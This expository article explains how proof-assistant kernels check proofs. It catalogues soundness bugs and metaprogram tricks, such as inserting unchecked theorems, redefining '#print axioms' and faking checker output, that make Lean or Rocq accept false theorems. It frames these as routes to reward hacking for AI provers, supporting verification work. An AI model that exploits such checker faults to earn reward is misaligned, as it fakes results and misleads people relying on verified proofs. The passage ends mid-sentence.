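# Kernel bugs and reward hacking in machine-verified mathematics

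## What a proof assistant checks and what its kernel does

A proof assistant is a program that checks mathematical proofs written in a formal language. The user enters definitions, states a theorem and supplies a proof, and the program accepts the proof or reports an error. The best-known proof assistants are Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle and the HOL systems. Mathematicians use them to check research results, and engineers use them to prove that software or hardware meets its specification. Leonardo de Moura launched Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013, according to the introduction of the official Lean tutorial. The current version, Lean 4, dates from 2023. For this version, Lean's developers rewrote almost the whole system in Lean itself but left the kernel in C++ (Broekhoff 2025, *Don't trust, verify*).

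The kernel is the part of a proof assistant that checks finished proofs, and the rest of the system relies on it. If the kernel has a fault, it may accept an invalid proof. This matters more now that AI systems also write proofs, because developers can train such a system by rewarding whatever the checker accepts, and exploiting a fault in the checker may be easier for the system than proving the theorem. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning the reward in training without doing the intended task. A very small theorem is enough to show exactly what the kernel checks, and therefore where such faults can occur.

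### One small theorem, as the user types it

The theorem has two assumptions, p and q, and concludes "p and q". In Lean a user could type it like this:

```
theorem both (p q : Prop) (hp : p) (hq : q) : p ∧ q := by
  apply And.intro
  exact hp
  exact hq
```

The name `both` is arbitrary. The brackets introduce two propositions, p and q, a proof `hp` of p, and a proof `hq` of q. The statement comes after the last colon on that line, and the proof comes after `by`.

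The notation `hp : p` is deliberately the same as the one a programmer would use to declare that `n` is a number. Every expression in Lean has a type. The number 3 has the type `Nat` of natural numbers, and a proposition is itself a type, whose elements are its proofs. Proving p therefore means writing an expression of type p. An implication from p to q is the type of functions that take a proof of p and return a proof of q. Logicians call this idea propositions as types, or the Curry–Howard correspondence. The Lean tutorial also offers a less philosophical reading, which treats the idea as a coding trick where a true proposition is a type with something in it and a false one is an empty type. Under either reading, checking a proof means checking that an expression has the right type, which can be done mechanically.

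The three lines after `by` are tactics. Lean's *Tactics*, a chapter of the same tutorial, describes tactics as instructions for building a proof, like a textbook's instruction to apply the previous lemma and simplify. Lean starts with one goal, `p ∧ q`. The rule `And.intro` combines a proof of a and a proof of b into a proof of "a and b", so `apply And.intro` replaces the goal with two smaller ones, p and q. The line `exact hp` proves p, and `exact hq` proves q.

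When no goals remain, the tactics have built a proof term, the complete formal object that encodes the proof. The command `#print both` displays it, and apart from notation it amounts to `And.intro hp hq` with the assumptions in front. The user could have typed that term directly. A tactic can be a large program that searches for minutes, but the kernel checks only the resulting term.

### What the elaborator adds

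The elaborator is the part of Lean that turns what a user writes into complete terms for the kernel. According to the Lean reference manual, a parser turns characters into a syntax tree, Lean expands abbreviations (macros), and the elaborator translates the result into a much simpler core language. The elaborator runs tactics as part of this translation. Lean processes the file one command at a time and adds each accepted definition or theorem to the environment, the record of everything accepted so far, so that later commands can build on it.

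In the small theorem the elaborator has little to do. It replaces the sign `∧` with the constant `And`, and it fills in two arguments that the user left out, because `And.intro` also needs to know which two propositions it is joining. The full proof term is

```
fun (p : Prop) (q : Prop) (hp : p) (hq : q) => @And.intro p q hp hq
```

and the type that the user claims for it is

```
∀ (p : Prop) (q : Prop), p → q → And p q
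```

*Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024), which describes a second Lean checker that Carneiro wrote in Lean, reduces the core language to six kinds of expression: variables, universes (types of types, such as `Prop`), named constants, the application of a function to an argument, functions, and "for all" types. The arrow is a "for all" whose variable does not occur in what follows, so even this toy theorem uses all six. The kernel has a few more kinds, for local definitions, the fields of structures, and literal numbers and strings.

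For harder theorems, the elaborator has more to do, such as inferring missing arguments and translating recursive definitions. The kernel only checks the resulting term, which has every detail filled in.

### The kernel's type check

*Type Checking in Lean 4*, an online book for people who want to write their own checker, describes how the kernel checks a proof. The kernel first checks that the theorem's name is new, that the claimed statement is a type, and that every variable in the statement is introduced by a "for all" or a function. It then works out the type of the proof term and compares it with the claimed type.

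Most of the work in this example rests on a single rule, the one for applying a function:

*if f has type ∀ x : A, B, and a has type A, then f a has type B with a in place of x.*

The kernel goes through the four nested functions and records that p and q have type `Prop`, `hp` has type p, and `hq` has type q. It looks up `And.intro` in the environment and finds the type `∀ (a : Prop) (b : Prop), a → b → And a b`. The first argument, p, has type `Prop` as required, so the kernel substitutes p for a. It substitutes q for b in the same way, which leaves `p → q → And p q`. The remaining arguments must have types p and q, and `hp` and `hq` do, so the result has type `And p q`. The kernel puts the four assumptions back in front of this type, confirms that the result matches the claim, and adds the theorem to the environment. If the term had listed `hq` before `hp`, the kernel would have rejected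 it for giving a proof of q where a proof of p was required.

Here the two types agree symbol for symbol. Often they do not, and the kernel has to check whether they are definitionally equal, which roughly means that unfolding definitions and carrying out computations makes them the same. The course notes *Interactive Theorem Proving using Lean, Winter 2026/27* give a standard example. For a natural number x, `x + 0` is x by definition because of how Lean defines addition, while `0 + x = x` is true but needs a proof. Definitional equality also includes proof irrelevance, which means the kernel treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal.

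Carneiro showed in his 2019 thesis on Lean's type theory that no algorithm can decide definitional equality in every case, so the kernel uses an approximation. Broekhoff works through a case where the algorithm accepts that a equals b and that b equals c, but does not accept that a equals c. On contrived input the check may also run forever. Lean's developers regard these defects as harmless in practice. The defects don't threaten soundness, because at worst they stop the kernel from accepting a valid proof. Soundness would be at risk if the kernel accepted two different terms as equal.

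### Inductive types, and why False proves everything

`And` and `Nat` are both inductive types. A user defines an inductive type by listing its constructors, the permitted ways to build an element. `Nat` has two constructors, zero and "successor of n", and `And` has one, `And.intro`. From the constructors Lean derives a recursor, the rule for using an element. The recursor of `Nat` builds a function on all the natural numbers from its value at zero and a way to get its value at n + 1 from its value at n. If the values are proofs, this is ordinary induction.

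The core language has no other form of recursion. When a programmer writes a function that calls itself, the elaborator must rewrite it using recursors. Every function written this way terminates, so the kernel does not need a separate check for infinite loops in definitions. It does need to check constructors. For example, a constructor cannot take as an argument a function whose input is the type being defined, because this kind of self-reference can lead to a contradiction.

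The proposition `False` is also an inductive type. *Notes on Lean* explains that it has no constructors, so nothing can build an element of it. A recursor requires a case for each constructor. Since `False` has none, its recursor can produce a result of any type from an element of `False` without handling any cases. Lean packages this as the rule `False.elim`, which takes a proof of `False` and returns a proof of any statement. The Lean manual's chapter on axioms has a two-line example that assumes `False` and derives 2 = 5.

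If a kernel accepts even one proof of `False`, anyone who knows how to construct that proof can use it to prove any conjecture and its negation. A fault that allows this is called a soundness bug.

### Axioms, sorry and the command that lists them

The 2 = 5 example doesn't require a bug, because Lean lets users declare axioms. An axiom is a name with a type but no proof. The kernel checks that the type is well-formed and accepts the axiom, whether or not it is true. It cannot check whether a new axiom is consistent with the others.

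Lean comes with three standard axioms, and a great deal of ordinary mathematics depends on them.

- `propext` states that two propositions are equal if each implies the other.
- `Classical.choice` turns the bare knowledge that a type has an element into a particular element.
- `Quot.sound` concerns quotients, the types one gets by treating related elements as the same; it states that two related elements do become equal in the quotient. The real numbers are among the many types that people construct with quotients, according to teaching material from Lean Forward.

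The law of excluded middle, that every proposition is either true or false, follows from these axioms by Diaconescu's theorem. Carneiro's thesis also showed that Lean's logic with the three axioms is consistent if standard set theory plus some axioms about very large sets (n inaccessible cardinals, for every finite n) is consistent. That proof covered an earlier version of Lean, and Carneiro notes that it doesn't apply directly to Lean 4, which added features that change the theory.

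`sorry` is Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. A user can write `sorry` at a step they want to finish later, and Lean accepts the theorem with a warning. Lean fills the gap with a special axiom, `sorryAx`, and everything that uses the unfinished theorem then depends on `sorryAx` too. This dependence is easy to overlook because Lean's editor shows a blue double check mark beside a theorem even when a lemma it relies on contains a `sorry`.

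The command `#print axioms` catches this by listing every axiom that a theorem uses, directly or through other theorems. It reports none for the small theorem above, and some or all of the three standard axioms for most research mathematics. If `sorryAx` appears, part of the proof is missing. The list may also include axioms for native evaluation, a method in which Lean runs compiled code and accepts the result, so the proof also depends on the compiler being correct. According to the Lean manual's account of proof validation, versions up to 4.28 used a single axiom for this, `Lean.trustCompiler`, and since version 4.29 the tactics that use native evaluation introduce a separate axiom for each computation. Any other name on the list is an assumption that someone added, and the theorem is only as reliable as that assumption.

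### The de Bruijn criterion

The reason for this division of labour is the de Bruijn criterion, named after the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn, which says that a small separate program should be able to check every proof. In Adam Chlipala's formulation, which *Type Checking in Lean 4* quotes, a proof assistant meets the criterion if it produces proof terms in a small kernel language, even if it uses complicated procedures to find them. A reader can then ignore bugs in the search when deciding whether to believe the theorem. The Rocq Prover manual gives the same reason for keeping its kernel separate from its tactics. Isabelle and the HOL systems work somewhat differently, in that only the kernel can create theorems, one inference at a time, and it need not keep a proof term afterwards.

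A separate program can check Lean proofs. Lean can export its declarations and terms to a plain text file, and a checker written in any programming language can read that file without running the author's code. Writing such a checker is "not an afternoon project", according to the book, but an amateur can do it. Several independent kernels exist, including nanoda.

The criterion allows code outside the kernel to use definitions that the kernel would reject. Aesop, a proof-search library for Lean, uses such a definition in its search. Its developers marked the definition `unsafe`, which keeps it out of proofs. Nobody who relies on a proof that Aesop found has to worry about the definition, because it never appears in the proof term.

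Proof assistants are attractive for AI because, in principle, the source of a proof does not matter. The kernel checks a term from a language model the same way it checks a term from a professor. The claim is strongest for exported proofs. Someone who only sees Lean accept a file also trusts the parser, the elaborator and whatever else ran in the same session, which is reasonable when the author is honest. But Lean's developers, in their advice on validating a Lean proof, class unreviewed AI-generated proofs as possibly malicious and recommend much stricter checks for them.

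The trusted base is everything that must work correctly for an accepted proof to be a real one, and it is larger than the kernel alone. The claim can fail in four ways:

1. The kernel can be faulty and accept a term that proves nothing, and soundness bugs have in fact occurred in the kernel of Lean 4, as Carneiro acknowledges.
2. Code that runs during compilation can interfere with Lean's records, and in a discussion on Lean Zulip (2023), the community's chat forum, Kevin Buzzard showed a "theorem" of `False` for which `#print axioms` reported no axioms.
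3. The script that runs the check can misread the verdict, which is why Jason Rute warned on Lean Zulip (2025) that a checking tool should not rely on `#print axioms`, a piece of user-interface code that may have bugs of its own.
4. The statement can be wrong, so that the proof is flawless and the theorem is not the one its author had in mind.

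## Soundness bugs in proof assistant kernels

A soundness bug is a fault that makes the kernel accept a proof of `False`. Such a bug is the most direct way for a false theorem to pass. Most kernel faults do less harm, because they make the kernel crash, run forever or reject a valid proof.

*The Equational Theories Project* (2025), which reports on a large algebra collaboration that used Lean, states that a proof of `False` is evidence of a soundness bug only if it uses no assumptions beyond those that come with the system. In Lean these are the three standard axioms. Anyone can prove `False` by assuming two contradictory statements, and a kernel that accepts such a proof is working correctly.

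### Soundness, consistency and completeness

The rules of a type theory are distinct from the kernel, the program that applies them. Logicians write ⊢ e : α when the rules give the term e the type α. The rules are consistent if no term e satisfies ⊢ e : `False`. The kernel receives e and α and accepts or rejects them.

- The kernel is sound if it accepts e as a proof of α only when ⊢ e : α.
- The kernel is complete if it accepts e as a proof of α whenever ⊢ e : α.

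A sound kernel for consistent rules can never accept a proof of `False`. If a kernel accepts one, either the rules are inconsistent or the program implements them incorrectly. Inconsistent rules are more disruptive to fix, because the logic has to change and legitimate proofs may stop working. An implementation bug can be patched, and proofs that didn't depend on it will normally still check.

Rocq once had a problem of the first kind. Its library of sets assumed the axiom of propositional extensionality (`propext` in Lean), which turned out to contradict Rocq's guard condition, the test for whether a recursive function is acceptable. According to *critical-bugs.md*, where Rocq's developers record serious bugs, the library had been inconsistent from its start in version 6.1. The developers tightened the guard condition in October 2014. The file classes the problem as an incompatibility discovered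 late rather than a bug proper, because the program implemented its rules correctly.

Completeness matters much less than soundness, because a user whose valid proof is rejected sees an error message and can write the proof differently, whereas a soundness bug gives no warning. No kernel for Lean can be complete and always finish, since no algorithm decides definitional equality in every case. Carneiro's specification of the kernel's equality test requires only that two terms be equal whenever the test returns true. They may also be equal when it returns false.

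The website Lean Kernel Arena runs different Lean checkers on a common set of test files. It ranks them first by how few invalid proofs they accept, then by how few valid proofs they reject, and then by speed. In the site's *Checker "official"*, version 4.35.0 of Lean's own kernel rejects all 150 invalid proofs and accepts all 97 valid ones. This result is weaker than it looks because some of the invalid proofs were included to reproduce known bugs.

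### Bugs elsewhere that look like soundness bugs

People sometimes report a proof of `False` when the kernel has made no mistake. Kurkiewicz (2024), in *not a soundness issue*, posted a file in which Lean 4.9.0-rc1 seemed to prove `False` without an error. Kyle Miller ran `#print axioms` on the lemma behind it and found `sorryAx`. A tactic had failed and inserted `sorry` without showing the usual warning, but the kernel had recorded the gap correctly. The next release candidate displayed the missing error.

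Rocq has a similar fault in `Print Assumptions`, its counterpart to `#print axioms`. Rocq's universe check stops a type from containing itself. Users can switch the check off, and the command is supposed to report every theorem that relies on this. VulnCheck's *Coq and Rocq Prover Print Assumptions Omits Unsafe Universe Checking*, a security advisory for versions up to 9.2.0, describes how a definition that passes through a module can lose the record that the check was off. Rocq's developers had known about the bug for years, and their file lists it as unfixed from version 8.6 onwards. It also notes that `coqchk`, Rocq's separate checker, rejects the resulting file.

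Compiler bugs are harder to classify. In *Yet another UInt64 miscompilation*, Irving (2025) defined a 64-bit number that Lean's kernel evaluated to 2^64 − 1 and its compiled code evaluated to 1. Together, the two results prove `False`. The kernel's value was correct, and the proof relies on an axiom added by native evaluation, so by the definition above this isn't a soundness bug in the kernel.

*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, presents a very short "proof" of the theorem, which received Lean's blue check marks. The proof relied on a function for extracting substrings, whose compiled version did not match its definition in Lean. Trail of Bits says this is not a kernel soundness issue, but a reader who looked only at the check marks could not have told that the proof was invalid.

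### Carneiro's consistency proof

There is strong evidence that Lean's rules are consistent, though it does not cover the code that implements them. Carneiro's 2019 thesis shows that the rules cannot derive `False` if, for every finite n, ZFC (the standard axioms of set theory) stays consistent when one adds the assumption that n inaccessible cardinals exist. An inaccessible cardinal is an infinite size so large that the usual ways of building new sets cannot produce a set of that size from smaller ones.

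The proof translates each Lean type into a set and each term of that type into an element of the set. A function type becomes a set of functions. A false proposition becomes the empty set, and a true proposition becomes a set with exactly one element, which fits Lean's rule that all proofs of a proposition are equal. The proof needs large cardinals because of Lean's universes. A universe such as `Type` has to be closed under forming function types and other types, and the sets below an inaccessible cardinal provide this closure. The next universe up needs a larger cardinal.

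The remaining step is to check that every rule respects the translation, so that if ⊢ e : α, the element for e is in the set for α. Then no term can have type `False`, because `False` translates to the empty set. Any single proof mentions only finitely many universes, so it needs only finitely many cardinals. The assumption is as weak as possible, because Lean can build models of ZFC with any finite number of inaccessibles.

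The theorem covers the kernel's rules but not the C++ program that implements them. If a line of C++ returns the wrong number, the kernel can accept a proof of `False` even though the theorem is true.

The old proof does not cover Lean 4 because Lean 4 added nested inductive types to the kernel and a rule called eta for structures, by which a structure equals the one rebuilt from its fields. Carneiro believes that the main results should still hold with the eta rule.

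When Carneiro began to verify a checker, he found an error in his own thesis. He had claimed to prove unique typing, which means that any two types of the same term are definitionally equal. The proof sorted typing derivations into numbered levels. It needed the substitution of a level-j term into a level-i term to land at level max(i, j), but substitution only guarantees level i + j. Unique typing is therefore a conjecture again. The consistency result stands because the thesis also describes a way to prove it without unique typing, but a proof that the checker itself is correct needs the conjecture in some form. The 2026 version of Carneiro's paper reports correctness proofs for parts of a kernel and one soundness bug found during that work.

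### From Lean 3 to Lean 4

Lean's designers wanted a small kernel partly because of periodic reports of soundness bugs in Rocq, which they attributed to its many interacting features. The plan seems to have worked for Lean 3. Carneiro notes that nobody reported a soundness bug in its kernel in its entire release history. However, it is unclear how hard anyone looked for one, since Lean 3 came before AI systems that could search a kernel for faults.

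Lean 4 kept the kernel in C++ but extended it, mostly for performance, and the extensions introduced soundness bugs. The additions Carneiro names are arithmetic on large numbers, nested inductive types and primitive projections. Each gives the kernel a second way to do something that it could already do, or that the elaborator used to do for it, and the fast way has to agree with the slow way on every input. Disagreements usually occur on unusual inputs. Carneiro explains that ordinary testing misses them because the developer never considered the error condition, and so never wrote a test for it.

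Lean 4's kernel, for example, had a bug in its handling of nested inductive types, which Lean (2026) fixed in version 4.32.2 on 28 July. An inductive type is nested if its definition uses the type inside another type, as when a tree's constructor takes a list of trees. Lean 3 translated such definitions into plain inductive types before passing them to the kernel. The translation was slow and did not handle every case, so Lean 4 moved the work into the kernel. The kernel now creates a temporary copy of "list of trees", checks the definition using the copy, and then removes the copy from the resulting recursor. Anything lost between those steps escapes the check, which is how the bug arose.

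### The remainder bug of January 2021

Lean 4 defines the number 1000 as the successor function applied to zero a thousand times. Computing with numbers in this form is too slow to be practical, so the kernel stores numerals as other programs do and calls C functions to add, multiply or divide them. It relies on these functions to give the same results as the definitions. This shortcut produced a clear example of a soundness bug while Lean 4 was still in development.

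For the remainder they did not. Lean defines the remainder of n divided by 0 as n. The C function returned 0. Himmel (2021), in *Contradiction?*, turned the mismatch into a proof of `False` in three steps:

1. Lean's library has a theorem that n mod 0 = n, which follows from the definition. For n = 1 it gives 1 mod 0 = 1.
2. Asked whether 1 mod 0 and 0 are definitionally equal, the kernel called the C function, received 0 and agreed. That gives 1 mod 0 = 0.
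3. Together the two equations give 1 = 0, and the library has a theorem that 1 is not 0.

`#print axioms` listed no axioms for the proof. Carneiro thought that lowering Lean's trust level to zero might switch off the C code, but it made no difference. He located the faulty line seven minutes after Himmel's message, and de Moura pushed a fix the same day. De Moura confirmed that the C versions of these functions are part of the trusted base and promised a setting to disable them. Carneiro also found the same mistake in the remainder function for integers, but de Moura replied that it could not affect proofs because the kernel never calls that function.

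The thread shows that an otherwise minor programming mistake, such as a wrong remainder in a C library, can become a soundness bug when a kernel relies on it.

The same risk extends to outside software such as GMP, the widely used arithmetic library that Lean relies on for very large numbers. According to the notes on version 4.33.1 (Lean, 2026), GMP versions before 6.3.0 contain bugs that can make Lean give unsound results in corner cases. Lean's portable Linux releases had been using GMP 6.1.2. The developers now require 6.3.0, and the kernel rejects numerals above 128 MB by default, partly to stay within the range where GMP is regularly used.

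Independent kernels can have soundness bugs too. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nat-rec-rules"* contains a file that defines the natural numbers with a wrong computation rule for their recursor. A checker that doesn't compare this rule with the correct one will use correct built-in arithmetic for concrete numbers and the wrong rule for everything else, and the two contradict each other. Nanoda accepted the resulting proof of `False` until its developer fixed the bug.

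### Three more routes to False in Lean 4

Lean's developers fixed three more faults in version 4.33.1, released on 21 August 2026. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported all three, using the company's internal models. The notes on version 4.34.0 from Lean (2026) describe the faults in enough detail to show what went wrong.

One bug concerned projections, which take a field out of a structure. Lean 4 made them a primitive operation of the kernel. A proof that some number has a certain property contains such a number, and one proof might contain 2 where another contains 3. Lean treats the two proofs as equal, so a user who could take the numbers out could prove 2 = 3. The kernel therefore has to recognise when a structure is a proof and forbid taking data from it. The function that decided this returned "not a proof" whenever it got stuck simplifying a type, instead of rejecting the term, and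 this made it possible to get around the restriction. Nanoda also accepted the bogus proof.

Another fault lay in a cache that, to save time, grouped together all the terms the kernel had found equal. The defect that Broekhoff described, in which Lean's equality test accepts that a equals b and that b equals c but not that a equals c, had seemed harmless, but the cache changes that assessment. The kernel accepted that a equals c if it had already compared a with b and b with c, and rejected it otherwise.

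Neither answer is a soundness error on its own, because the terms are equal and an incomplete test may fail to detect that. But the kernel gave both answers during the same piece of work, and a crafted input used the change to make it build a recursor whose type and computation rule did not match, which led to a proof of `False`. An OpenAI agent later produced two separate exploits, both of which Nanoda rejected. The kernel now stores only the exact pairs it has compared.

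The third fault was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that manages memory for programs written in Lean. The runtime stores the number of references to each object in a 32-bit counter and frees the object when the counter reaches zero. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, an input could make the counter exceed its maximum and wrap around. The kernel could then read memory that the runtime had already freed, and Selsam's exploit used this to prove `False`. The fault did not affect checkers that don't use Lean's runtime.

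According to the release notes, all three bugs need a deliberately constructed input. They therefore pose little risk to people who check only their own proofs, but anyone checking proofs from an AI system trained on whether the kernel accepts its output can't assume such inputs won't appear.

### The records of Rocq, Isabelle and the HOL systems

Rocq's developers have published the most detailed record of any of these systems. The edition of their file from version 8.20 goes back to version 8.0, about twenty years, and has 49 entries for bugs they fixed and six for bugs they had not. The developers sort the fixed ones by component:

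| Component | Fixed entries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conversion machines (fast evaluation) | 19 | In types with more than 256 constructors, some constructors became confused with each other |
| Universes | 7 | The kernel simplified a universe two levels up to one level up |
| Typing rules | 6 | The guard check lost track of which variable was which |
| Conflicts with library axioms | 6 | An axiom about floating-point comparison was false |
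| Module system | 5 | Compiled files left out some universe constraints |
| Primitive projections | 3 | The guard check skipped some arguments |
| Other | 3 | Unsafe settings disappeared from a report |

"Coq Coq Correct!" (2019), a paper from the MetaCoq project to verify a checker for Rocq, reported that one critical bug had been found each year on average. Rocq's list of critical bugs shows more than two a year. The list has grown since 2019, and its criteria are broad. One entry never reached a release, and several require a plugin or a hand-made file.

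Rocq's guard checker and module system have a deserved reputation for soundness bugs. Rocq lets a function call itself inside the core language, so the kernel has to make sure that the recursion ends. Suppose a function f promises a proof of `False` for every number n, and is defined as calling f on n again. The types are correct, but f never returns, so the guard checker has to reject it. Five of the fixed entries involve the guard condition. Lean avoids this check by building recursion from recursors, but this moves the complexity into generating the recursors correctly.

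Modules are another source of soundness bugs. A Rocq module bundles definitions, and a functor is a module that takes another module as input. The kernel has to carry every universe constraint across the boundary between them, because dropping one may allow a contradiction. Enrico Tassi found a bug of this kind by running `coqchk` on the Mathematical Components library, a large collection of ordinary mathematics. The file lists it as a bug that somebody could exploit by mistake.

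Fast evaluation, though, accounts for the most entries. Rocq can evaluate terms with an ordinary interpreter, with a virtual machine that runs bytecode, or by translating them to OCaml and compiling the result. The last two are much faster, and most of the 19 entries concern them. In one case, the translation gave two different Rocq names the same OCaml name, which made it possible to identify `True` with `False`. In another, present from version 8.5 to 8.16.0, compiled code compared the wrong components of two types. Sixteen of the 19 did not affect `coqchk`, nearly always because it omits the two faster methods. In Lean, too, the shortcuts have failed, and a simpler checker has sometimes caught the failure.

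Most entries also include a risk rating, such as "unlikely to be activated by chance". The chance of triggering a bug by accident is the right measure for an honest user, but it is much less informative about an opponent who is looking for the bug. One unfixed entry, for example, describes memory corruption that a user can trigger by evaluating badly typed terms. Someone replying in *How can Coq accept an unsound proof if the kernel is correct?*, a thread on Rocq's forum, concedes that no guarantee is left once a user has corrupted Rocq's memory, and isn't sure how to prevent it. People are still reporting new bugs. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-72714 rocq* (2026) tracks a way around the universe check that was reported in August 2026 and is fixed in the packages for Rocq 9.3.0.

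There is less evidence on Isabelle and the HOL systems. Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, his Machine Logic blog post on the Lean bug of late July, that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too and that another could turn up at any time. By 2021, two inconsistencies had been found in HOL Light, which has a very small kernel, one by Bob Solovay and the other by Tom Hales. John Harrison, HOL Light's author, later used the system itself to check a proof about the consistency of its logic.

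HOL Light's count of two and Rocq's count of 49 are not directly comparable, because Rocq's developers recorded everything they found, including near misses, while the HOL Light count includes only outright inconsistencies. HOL Light's smaller kernel probably also explains part of the difference, since it has less code to get wrong and none of the fast evaluation machines that caused so much trouble in Rocq.

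### Stérin's search with Claude Opus 4.6

A fairer comparison would use the same searcher to look for bugs in every kernel. Tristan Stérin came close to this in March 2026, when he used Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, to look for proofs of `False` in several systems. The search used about 72 hours of compute and hints from experts. It found seven proofs of `False` in Rocq, two in nanoda, one in lean4lean and none in Lean's official kernel.

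These figures can't be used to rank the systems, because the hints were unequal. A good hint directs the model to code where a fault is likely, so the kernel with the better hints will show more bugs even if the others have just as many. Rocq's kernel also has more features to search. Carneiro wrote lean4lean to closely mirror the C++ code, but it still had a fault that the search did not find in the original.

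The search did find a defect in Lean, a truncation bug that involves structures with 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) fields. A program that stores a number in 32 bits keeps only its remainder after division by 2^32, so 2^32 becomes 0 and 2^32 + 1 becomes 1. A kernel that truncates field numbers this way can treat a field far down the list as one of the first. None of Stérin's proofs of `False` is based on this defect.

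The search found no soundness bugs in Lean's official kernel, but at least five were found within six months of it. Version 4.32.1 of Lean (2026) fixed one on 22 July, the nested-type fix followed six days later, and Selsam reported the other three. All five already existed at the time of the search, unless someone introduced them after March. One of them, the reference count that wraps around, is another case of a number outgrowing 32 bits, and in this case 18 GB of memory was enough to prove `False`.

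## Code that runs while a proof is compiled

Lean can accept a false theorem even when its kernel has no bug. A Lean file contains programs as well as proofs, and Lean runs those programs while it compiles the file. A dishonest author can use them to change Lean's records, give the kernel malformed data, or tamper with the computer checking the proof.

### Why Lean runs its users' code

A metaprogram is code that runs inside Lean and builds or changes terms and declarations. Every tactic is a metaprogram, including the `apply` and `exact` in the small theorem about p and q. Lean's developers wrote the elaborator in Lean, so users can write new tactics in the same language as their theorems and use them later in the same file.

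Mathematicians gain a lot from being able to run their own code during compilation. Someone who keeps making the same routine argument can write a tactic for it, and someone working in a specialised field can add its usual notation. Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, also has metaprograms that state and prove lemmas. Its `mk_iff` attribute, for example, generates a standard lemma about an inductively defined proposition that would otherwise have to be written out each time. Automation accounted for more than 70% of build time, according to slides from an earlier stage of Lean 4's development. *A deep dive into Lean's processing pipeline* (Ullrich, 2026) reports that a server can build Mathlib's 9,000 or so files in nine and a half minutes while keeping about 23 processor cores busy throughout, and that one core would need more than three and a half hours.

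According to the *Files* section of Lean's manual, users can extend commands as well as tactics. They can also change the environment directly. In Lean 3 the environment was a C++ object, and users could only change it through a fixed set of functions. In Lean 4 it is an ordinary Lean data structure, and a metaprogram can build one with any contents. This has legitimate uses, such as saving an environment and reloading it later without rechecking every proof.

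Files that opt in to Lean's new module system have to mark their metaprograms with `meta`, which should make this code easier for a reviewer to find. But the module system exists mainly to avoid unnecessary rebuilding, and the marking doesn't stop a metaprogram from doing harm.

### What a metaprogram can do

Limperg (2023), in *PSA about trusting Lean proofs*, showed how easily a metaprogram can bypass the kernel. He defined a command that created a record for a theorem called `falso`, with the proposition `False` as both its statement and its proof. A proposition isn't a proof of itself, so the kernel would have rejected the record, but the command inserted it directly into the environment without sending it to the kernel.

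Lean treats everything in the environment as already checked by the kernel, so the kernel accepted the next theorem's use of `falso`. Kevin Buzzard's proof of `False` with no axioms used this trick. `#print axioms` listed none because the environment recorded `falso` as a theorem.

Replies to Limperg described several other ways to cheat:

- A metaprogram can delete a definition and put a different one in its place under the same name. Terms that use the name look the same as before but no longer mean the same thing.
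- It can add theorems that cite each other in a circle. Kyle Miller found that this defeated a simple check that he and Eric Wieser had just written.
- It can redefine Lean's own commands. Carneiro noted that a file can easily change what `def` or `#print axioms` means, so a reader can't rely on the output of a command that runs inside an untrusted file.
- It can write to disk. Buzzard observed that opening a Lean file could wipe a hard drive, and said that he marks students' work in a virtual machine. Anne Baanen pointed out that a file could replace the checking tool with a program that prints "Looks good to me".

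Lean's debugging option `debug.skipKernelTC` also turns off the kernel check. The manual's chapter on validating proofs gives it as an example of something only a dishonest author would use in a finished proof. The chapter also warns that once malicious code has compromised the user's system, "no further meaningful checks are possible" (Lean).

Carneiro did not regard Limperg's trick as a soundness bug, because the kernel never saw the bogus proof. He compared a proof assistant to a compiler and, in the spirit of the de Bruijn criterion, would leave the checking to a separate program. Others in the discussion were less satisfied. Petur Vetle argued that anyone who trusts Lean should be able to trust a proof that Lean accepts. Shreyas Srinivas worried about people who rely on a large library without reading all of it. Wieser thought that even an honest author might write a faulty attribute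 that added unchecked theorems.

Carneiro replied that this is practically impossible to do by accident, because it requires low-level functions that nobody uses in ordinary work. He is probably right about honest authors, but a system that searches for anything Lean will accept could still find the trick. Buzzard said in the same discussion that it would be interesting when language models discovered it and started using it to win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

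### Replaying the proofs

Three days after Limperg's post, Kim Morrison released lean4checker. It reads the declarations Lean saved when it compiled a file and sends each to the kernel again, without running the file's metaprograms. It rejects `falso` because the supposed proof has type `Prop` instead of `False`.

The first version did not replay constructors or recursors, because the kernel generates these itself when it accepts an inductive type. Henrik Böving asked whether somebody could exploit this, and Carneiro wrote a file that added a fake constructor to `False`. The tool ignored the constructor in that file, and when it checked a later file, it accepted the earlier one without checking it. Morrison changed the tool within about seven hours of its release. It now compares every saved constructor and recursor with the one the kernel generates, and its `--fresh` option rebuilds the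 whole environment, including everything the file imports.

Axiom Math doesn't take this precaution in *verify_proof*, its tool for comparing a submitted proof with a given statement. The tool relies on the Lean environment to behave correctly because this makes it faster. According to the documentation, a creative opponent could use metaprogramming to make an invalid proof appear valid. The company doesn't expect to fix this and recommends other tools for untrusted code.

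### Why .olean files are risky

After compiling a file, Lean saves the resulting environment in an `.olean` file. When another file imports the first one, Lean loads the saved environment without rerunning the original commands. Mathlib users can download these `.olean` files from a cloud cache instead of building the library themselves.

An `.olean` file is a copy of a block of memory, with objects already in the form Lean uses while it runs. It includes pointers, which are numbers that give the memory addresses of other objects. Lean maps the file into memory and starts following the pointers. It skips the step in which most programs read a saved file piece by piece, build new objects in memory, and can report an error when a piece makes no sense.

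This makes importing much faster. According to the earlier Lean slides, the time to import Mathlib fell from 10.6 to 1.5 seconds and the memory Lean allocated fell from 4.6 GB to 243 MB, but the files on disk grew from 436 MB to 3.1 GB.

Lean does not check whether the contents of an `.olean` file make sense. According to Lean's documentation, the function that reads these files has no access to the type of the saved data, so the caller has to know it. If the caller assumes the wrong type, the behaviour is undefined, meaning there is no guarantee about what the program will do next. Somebody who writes an `.olean` file by hand can include a pointer to the wrong place or a string with invalid contents. lean4checker has the same weakness because it also reads `.olean` files.

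### Hanson's malformed number

Böving, who works on Comparator, had expected an attack through `.olean` files to need some clever trick with pointers. The example in Hanson (2026), in *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit*, which James Hanson posted on 4 January, needed only a short Lean file and one bad number. It worked as follows:

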